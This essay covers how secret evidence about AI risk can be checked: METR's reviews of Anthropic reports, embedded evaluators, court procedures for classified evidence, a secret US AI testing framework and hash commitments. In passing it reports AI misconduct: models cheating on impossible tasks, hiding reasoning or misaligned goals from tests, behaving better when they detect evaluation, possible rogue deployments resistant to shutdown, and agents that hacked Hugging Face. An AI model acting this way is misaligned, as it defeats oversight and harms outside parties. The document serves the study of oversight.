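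METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the report without redactions, an internal team's draft critique, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR published these questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

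METR asked Anthropic how far training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This matters because a model penalized for certain thoughts may stop writing them down. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who could only read the finished report would have had no reason to ask about this.

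METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, which is very little evidence, though that employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into each model.

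METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with points METR raised. Anthropic had the right under a non-disclosure agreement to examine the review before publication, and made no changes.

### Testing the redactions

METR used the same four tests to assess the redactions in both of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applies them to the five passages Anthropic had removed from its report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

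| Test | What METR asked | What it found in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked in the public version |
| Justification | Does the stated reason fit the text? | Broadly yes, though one label was incomplete |
| Balance | Does the company's legitimate interest justify the loss to the public? | Yes for all five, though part of one could come out at little cost |
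| Materiality | Does the missing text bear on any point where METR disagrees with the company? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, but agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. A reader who saw only the redacted version could not have made these small corrections.

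By these tests, the water-plant team could redact the exact commands but not the number of failed runs.

The tests cover only text that a company wrote and then removed, so they do not catch evidence that it never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automating research. It notes that the report had no specific redactions to comment on but relied heavily on private tests and an internal survey. METR did not review whether leaving that material out was appropriate. It took the same position in March 2026 on what Anthropic had told it in private correspondence.

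### Points settled in private

In that correspondence, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points for the 2026 review, and some of the answers changed its mind. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models had. METR complained that the company had not explained why, then withdrew the complaint after Anthropic explained privately. It withdrew another after learning that the model generally did write out its reasoning when it cheated on a set of impossible tasks.

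METR also downgraded a significant problem to a minor one. It had wanted more information about a scan of Anthropic's training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but said that people had done a basic check of these and found that they looked no worse than the rest.

In each case the public learns that METR was satisfied with an answer, but not always what the answer was. METR labelled these points as resolved by private correspondence, so a reader can at least count them and see where the verdict depends on hidden evidence.

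A private answer can also make a reviewer trust other evidence less. Opus 4.6 had done worryingly well on a test of finishing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR then worried slightly less about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

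METR agreed, or mostly agreed, with every major claim except Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) from the company's tests. METR marked its agreement with that claim "Uncertain". It knew of several minor instances of bad behaviour that the tests had missed, so there might be others. It also expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, which could lead it to behave better than it otherwise would.

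METR rated the information behind the claim as sufficient and the reasoning as the problem, so more disclosure would not have settled this. A member of the public who read all five redacted passages would probably have remained just as unsure. METR's overall conclusion was that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident in that conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence that anybody could see.

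Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of METR's criticisms, and METR then reviewed the new version. METR published both reviews and recommends the earlier one to readers because it describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing both is good practice, because outsiders with only the second review would not know that 2 significant and 6 minor problems had disappeared between February and March.

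The agreement gave Anthropic a general veto over publication, which METR said it hoped to remove from future arrangements. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was conducting a review, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. In May 2026 METR published its original review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much anyway. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A recipient told only that METR agreed would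 not have known about the survey's flaws or that the agreement depended on later evidence.

### Four companies and one attack

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with arguments that the company had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and supervised them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to shut it down.

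The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but each decided which of its private information METR could include. METR was unusually frank about the other limits. A company could withdraw at any time before approving its information for release, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

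The right to leave silently is the most damaging of these. Companies that expected a bad finding had the most reason to leave, so those that stayed may look safer than the industry as a whole. Outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

These terms did not become the minimum for later reviews. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

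METR next investigated an attack that had already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its work, it carried out this "brief independent investigation" in partnership with OpenAI and published it on 26 August. The investigation's title covers only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the decisions of OpenAI's managers. Outsiders could not have studied the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation. But OpenAI could hardly have denied that the attack happened, because Hugging Face had its own records of it. If a company gets a dangerous result in a private test, there is no outside victim with such records.

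In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, draws a further lesson from the attack. Apollo points out that outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. The problem at OpenAI arose much earlier, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. A reviewer would have to be inside the company during development.

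### Proposals for auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had already described what a permanent system might look like. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developers' practices against relevant standards. This auditing depends on deep and secure access to private information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, how it protects models from theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

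They propose four levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell how much an audit proves. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. By this scale, a company that tried to fool a reviewer in 2026 might well have succeeded.

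Several of the proposals address the problems in METR's reviews. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a company and an auditor in either direction. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted copy. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they change. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

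The proposal has many authors, some of whom work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, another evaluation group. All three would be natural candidates to do the auditing, which gives these authors a stake in the proposal, though few other people have the experience to write one like it.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. His first step was embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

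Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrowly defined redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

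The other reviewers at Anthropic have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, started in that tier.

A separate METR project, which began before the September pledges, shows that a reviewer with extensive access may still be unable to disclose important evidence. Over about eleven weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.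 It acknowledged that much of the hidden material was open to several interpretations and that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument about an information hazard, though a company that only wanted to keep its lead could also make it. Letting a regulator read the unredacted version would weaken the commercial excuse for secrecy without giving rivals the roadmap.

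The access still showed that a public statement by Anthropic was true but misleading, which outsiders could not have discovered. In August the company had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

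OpenAI began its own pilot in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The tasks are fairly narrow. Transluce, for instance, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

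The access is also narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without the company's advance approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

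The rule about conversations is a serious weakness. An employee may be willing to mention an awkward fact to a reviewer informally, but not once the employer has joined the discussion. By contrast, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for a voluntary step, but that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord of September, in which companies agreed to independent assessment.

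### How much these reviews can bear

All these arrangements depend on goodwill. The companies choose their reviewers and can decline to invite them back, and METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions in the four-company report. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR has still published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. It released its November reports, including the one on the early-warning threshold, in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. But outsiders can't see which criticisms METR dropped or softened. Brundage and colleagues want insurers and government purchasers to ask for audits, which would give companies a reason to cooperate even after a bad review.

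Negotiated redactions are easier to defend if the reviewer can say what is missing and whether it matters. In the water-plant case, the engineer needs to tell the operator that the missing text contains commands but no failed runs, and that she would reach the same verdict if she had to defend it to other experts who had read everything.

The number of reviewers is another concern. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people cannot read everything, but they may not have to. If 5% of a company's internal test records show a problem, a reviewer who reads 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing it. If the problem appears in one record in 10,000, the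 chance is below 1%. A small team that is free to choose which records it reads can therefore detect common problems, but it will usually miss rare ones unless an employee tells it where to look.

Adding reviewers helps most if they make different mistakes. If a second engineer, as careful as the first and independent of her, also reads all the water-plant transcripts and confirms the danger, the operator's estimate rises from 75% to 96%. METR has assessed all four companies in its May report and now has staff working inside two of them, so anything it tends to miss could affect what the public hears about most of the industry.

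Secrecy makes this worse. According to Clubic, the METR staff embedded at Anthropic are not allowed to share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. That protects the company's secrets, but it also makes the reviewers another small group that cannot share what it knows. The water-plant company can find independent reviewers more easily, because many engineers understand pumps and controllers and have never worked in AI. It could ask two of them, from different firms, to write their verdicts before they speak to each other.

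## How courts and governments handle secret evidence

The water-plant company can decide whether to invite a reviewer and on what terms, but people need firmer protection when the state uses secret evidence to lock them up or close their business. Suppose a government department believes the company's warning and orders the operator to shut its plant. The operator sues, and the department refuses to produce the transcripts in open court.

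### A judge who reads alone

The judge could read the transcripts in camera, meaning in private, without the operator or its lawyers, and then rule. Only one more person would learn the secret, and the department would know that someone with power to overrule it would read the transcripts. American judges can do the same under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with nine exemptions. Congress explicitly gave them this power over classified records in 1974, after the Supreme Court had held that the Act did not let judges inspect such records to check whether they were properly classified.

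Judges sometimes accept a claim of secrecy without examining the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who died in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the plane had been testing secret electronic equipment and refused to show the report even to the trial judge. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, reasoning that a court should not insist on reading a document if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger to military secrets. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described an engine fire and the absence of heat shields that Air Force orders required, and it contained little about the equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court declined to reopen the case, partly because officials might honestly have feared revealing how the plane worked. A judge who had read the report in 1950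 could have quickly separated the maintenance failures from the electronics.

A judge who examines the secret evidence still hears only one side. The operator's engineers would probably start by asking whether the replica still had its factory password, but a judge who has never seen a controller is unlikely to ask that.

### Summaries in American criminal trials

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 deals with what officials call graymail, in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. Before the trial, prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them withhold classified items or give the defence a summary or an admission of the relevant facts instead. The defence must then give notice of any classified information it expects to use. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed, to decide what is admissible,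 and defence lawyers with security clearance can present arguments there.

Prosecutors can then offer a summary in place of the secret. The judge must accept it if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If it does not, and the Attorney General still refuses to disclose the secret, the judge normally dismisses the charges but can impose a lesser penalty, such as striking a witness's testimony. The government can keep its secret but may lose the case as a result, which discourages bluffing. The defendant has less protection at the first step, because the judge has to guess what would help the defence without hearing from it.

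A summary can also omit what a listener needs to judge it. In 2006 a jury was deciding whether Zacarias Moussaoui, who had admitted conspiring with al-Qaeda, should be executed. His lawyers wanted testimony from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks and was in CIA custody. The courts borrowed the Act's approach, and the jury heard a written summary of Mohammed's interrogations instead. The summary helped Moussaoui, because Mohammed denied that Moussaoui had been part of the September 11 plot. But it omitted that the CIA had waterboarded Mohammed, which matters in deciding how far to believe him.

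### Special advocates

British governments have used secret evidence more often outside criminal trials, to deport terrorism suspects or restrict their movements. In deportation cases, a panel of advisers used to hear the secret evidence. After the European Court of Human Rights found that this system gave too little protection, Parliament created special advocates for these cases in 1997.

The government divides its evidence into open and closed material. The special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, reads the open material and talks to the affected person. After the government hands over the closed material, the advocate may not discuss the case with that person without the court's permission. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues for moving some of the closed material into the open and challenges the rest. The judge writes one judgment for the public and a closed one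 for those who have seen all the evidence.

The ban on communication protects secrets that an advocate's questions could give away. For example, asking "Where were you on 4 March?" reveals that somebody was watching that day. But the ban starts once the advocate has seen the secret evidence and knows what to ask. The advocate can apply for permission to ask a question, but the government sees the application and learns what the advocate is planning. In 2011, when ministers proposed using closed hearings in ordinary civil claims, 57 special advocates told them that the procedure was inherently unfair. Parliament still approved the extension in 2013.

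Special advocates do find mistakes. In 2006 one noticed that the government had given incompatible accounts of the same false passport in two cases. The error came to light only because that advocate happened to be acting in both.

### The duty to tell people enough to answer

In *A and Others v United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of men whom Britain had detained without charge after the September 11 attacks. It accepted that a state could withhold evidence to protect its sources. But it held that a special advocate could not do much for a detainee who didn't know enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. A man accused of attending a named training camp between certain dates can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him, but a man accused only of belonging to a terrorist group can do little except deny it.

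The court found the procedure unfair to four of the men. Two had faced mainly general claims of membership. The other two had seen evidence that they moved large sums of money, but the evidence connecting the money to terrorism was kept secret from them.

Four months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. The government must give the suspect enough information about the allegations to instruct lawyers effectively, but need not reveal the sources or details of the evidence. If the open case consists only of general assertions and the decision rests solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is.

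A sufficient gist for the plant operator might be that an AI model can take over this make of controller through its remote connection. The operator could then reply that it removed the connection last year. Saying only "We have evidence that your plant is in danger" would not be enough.

The Court of Appeal had suggested that a hearing might be fair without such a gist if nothing the suspect said could change the outcome. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment in the Lords, answered that judges can seldom be sure of this, because a case that looks conclusive may collapse once the suspect explains the facts. He also thought that suspects and their families would resent a decision if they were never told the reasons for it. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European ruling obliged him to. He thought the ruling was wrong and might well destroy the system of control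 orders.

His worry was reasonable. If only three people attended a meeting, even mentioning the meeting may expose the informant, so the government has to choose between protecting the informant and keeping the restriction. After the ruling, the Home Secretary dropped the order against AF rather than disclose more. The public could not tell whether this meant freeing a dangerous man to protect a source or giving up a weak case. The rule still seems right when someone's liberty is at stake, because the suspect is often the only person who could show that a confident official is mistaken.

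The duty to disclose the gist of secret evidence is narrower where less is at stake. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to apply it automatically to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was claiming discrimination. A company fighting an order to close a plant could not be certain of receiving a gist either.

### Latif v. Obama and the reliability of official records

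Before a judge can decide whether a secret statement is true, someone has to establish that the person it is attributed to made it. Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, had been in the American prison at Guantánamo Bay since January 2002. The government's case depended mainly on one intelligence report summarising an interrogation in which, according to the government, he said he had been recruited, gone to Afghanistan and served with the Taliban at the front. Latif said he had travelled to get treatment for an old head injury, and that the interrogators had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him. In 2010 a trial judge found the report too unreliable and ordered his release.

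In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned that decision by two votes to one and sent the case back. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the majority, relied on the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence that they did not. She held that the trial judge should have presumed that the report accurately recorded what Latif said. Latif could rebut that presumption, and it did not cover whether his words were true. She argued that judges have no special expertise in assessing wartime intelligence records, and that they should respect the executive's work because of the separation of powers.

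Judge David Tatel dissented, noting that courts usually apply this presumption to records such as tax receipts, which officials produce by routine methods that everyone understands. Officers had produced this report "in the fog of war", by a secret method that the judges knew almost nothing about. The distinction between what Latif said and whether it was true also gave him little protection, because an accurate record of his words would have been enough for the government to win.

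A prisoner's words may pass through an interpreter, a note-taker and a report writer before they reach the file, and each of them can lose or change something. Under the majority's rule, the court presumes that all three got it right, and the prisoner must show otherwise without being able to question them. Tatel, in dissent, had the better argument. The government could justify the presumption by comparing a sample of such reports with recordings and telling the court how often they matched. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2012, and Latif died at Guantánamo that September.

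### Legislators who may not speak

Courts usually see secret evidence because somebody has sued or faces charges. People who don't know that a secret programme targets them can't sue over it, so the main check is often a briefing to a few legislators. American law requires the president to report covert actions to the intelligence committees of both chambers. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. They have often had to attend without staff, and they are not allowed to discuss what they hear with colleagues.

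Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended such a briefing in July 2003 on the warrantless surveillance programme that Gonzales later defended. The same day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices. When *The New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005, President Bush said that congressional leaders had heard about it more than a dozen times. Rockefeller then released his letter.

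Bush's statement was true, but listeners could easily take it to mean that the leaders had approved. Sagar's objection to secret committees applies here, because citizens cannot tell whether silent legislators approve if those legislators are not allowed to disagree in public. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, thought Rockefeller was making excuses. Roberts recalled Rockefeller supporting the programme in briefings, and said that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive.

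A legislator who objects to a secret programme can protest in writing, demand further briefings, delay a nomination or oppose a budget, but colleagues who don't know about the programme may see no reason to help. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the intelligence committee can vote to make information public, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. But the Senate can discipline a member who reveals secrets, and the agencies may stop sharing secrets with that member.

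In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he followed the secrecy rules and did not reveal the interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew that this was wrong but could not say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents on the bulk collection of telephone records.

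Committees could make it clearer what their silence means without revealing any programme. For example, they could publish how many members had objected in writing during the year, or let members say publicly that a briefing should not count as consent.

### The classified test for AI models

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination in consultation with other officials.

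The order also called for a voluntary framework. Developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that adversaries could use published tests to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer could also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or not, and the model's score would then mean little.

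Hickok complains that an intelligence agency helps design the tests and then decides which models cross the threshold. Under the order, other agencies also help design the tests, and the NSA's director must consult several officials, but all of them belong to the executive branch. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. If the NSA approved a dangerous model, an outsider could not tell whether the model had passed a good test or a poor one. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it might want early use of a model that is good at finding security flaws. That does not show bias, but it is a reason to have a second body with security clearance repeat some of the tests and report to Congress how often the two disagree.

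### The unpublished framework

The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the voluntary framework, which policymakers expected to see. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August an official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, only participating companies were to get the details. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials reviewed the text that day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

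Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed-source models, which outsiders cannot download and run. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked to explain the decision, and that people in the industry feared that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

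Critics came from both left and right. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It warned that people would suspect favouritism whether a model passed or failed. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, drew a comparison with banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*).

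This goes further than the secrecy in the British cases. AF could not see the evidence against him, but he could read the law under which the Home Secretary had acted. A small developer outside the briefings cannot read the rules for deciding whether the framework covers its model. Participation is voluntary, so this is less serious than secret rules for detaining people. But the government had other means of pressure, such as the export controls it had used in June to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

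### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, its legal basis, the participants, and the criteria for choosing who gets early access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The group also wanted the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse, set up under the same order, for information about software flaws. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the legal protection that companies rely on when they share such information, and the group argued that legislators should first know how the programme worked.

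The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them.

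| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal discussion |
| A draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal discussion |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

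The case for withholding the messages is fairly good. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and publishing the names would also show thieves which organisations had an unreleased model.

The government's case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later. The 2009 classification order lets officials classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official directly involved. The claim that the framework is internal discussion is also hard to accept if these are the seven pages that officials went over with the companies. Even if some passages deserve protection, the Freedom of Information Act requires the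 government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them, and a definition of "covered model" seems easy to separate.

A judge could settle much of this by reading the 60 pages in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling by 6 November.

Meanwhile the public lost another source of information when the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress began asking why in August. Two anonymous former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics would influence the findings, while others thought the connection might bring the centre more money and attention.

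On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The White House also repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The article gives no basis for the assessment, so a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption early would have little to rely on beyond the government's word.

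## Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

A bank that has only the government's word about cryptography would like proof, and so would the plant operator. The holder of a secret document can prove certain things about it mathematically to everyone at once, without a judge or reviewer reading it. These proofs usually establish less than the recipient wants to know.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to make two files that share a code. A holder can therefore seal a document in public by publishing its code, which cryptographers call a hash commitment. The water-plant team would do it like this:

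1. Write the document, for example "The model took control of the pumps in 12 of 40 runs."
2. Add a long string of random characters to the end.
3. Compute the hash of the sentence and the string together, and publish it somewhere the team can't alter later, such as a newspaper or a public mailing list.
4. When it is safe, release the sentence and the string. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

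The random string is needed because the claim is short. Without it, an outsider who guessed the wording could hash all 41 versions of the sentence, from "0 of 40" to "40 of 40", and see which one matched. A random 128-bit string gives each version about 3 × 10³⁸ possible endings, too many to try. The team must keep the string secret until the opening and must not lose it, because nobody can check the sentence without it.

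To cheat, the team would need two documents with the same hash, such as one that reports 12 successes and one that reports none. For a hash of 224 bits, the best general method takes about 2¹¹² attempts. At a trillion attempts a second, that would take more than a hundred trillion years.

The commitment proves that the document existed when the hash appeared and hasn't changed since. This would answer a suspicion that the team wrote its transcripts after a real attack made the news. It doesn't prove that the document is true, important or typical, because the team could commit to an invented transcript just as easily. A bluffer could publish a hash too, so the operator should hardly change its estimate until the team opens the commitment and shows the evidence.

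### Opening only the successes

A holder can also seal many claims and open only the flattering ones. Suppose a forecaster seals twenty predictions, each with a one in four chance of coming true, and later opens the five that did. The forecaster looks skilled, because the chance of getting five out of five right by luck is only about 1 in 1,000. But the chance of getting at least five right out of twenty is about 59%. A less scrupulous forecaster can seal ten predictions along with their opposites, which guarantees ten successes.

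The remedy is for the holder to publish at the start the number of commitments and a fixed date for opening all of them. Recipients can then count anything still sealed after that date as a failure. The holder should name the one place where it publishes commitments, or it could keep a second list elsewhere. If a document will still be dangerous on the opening date, an independent reviewer can open it in private and report whether the claim was right.

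### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used hash commitments to support a claim that outsiders could not check. It said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first.

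In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have endangered users. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes, made with the standard function SHA-3, and promised to replace each with the underlying document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

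In a footnote, they conceded that the hashes proved nothing about what the files contained, and that the files "could be empty". The files aren't empty, because anyone can hash an empty file and none of the 15 codes matches the result, but they could contain nonsense. Even if all 15 turn out to be genuine, they support only a small part of a claim about thousands of flaws. They are also not a typical sample, because Anthropic chose the ones its article mentioned.

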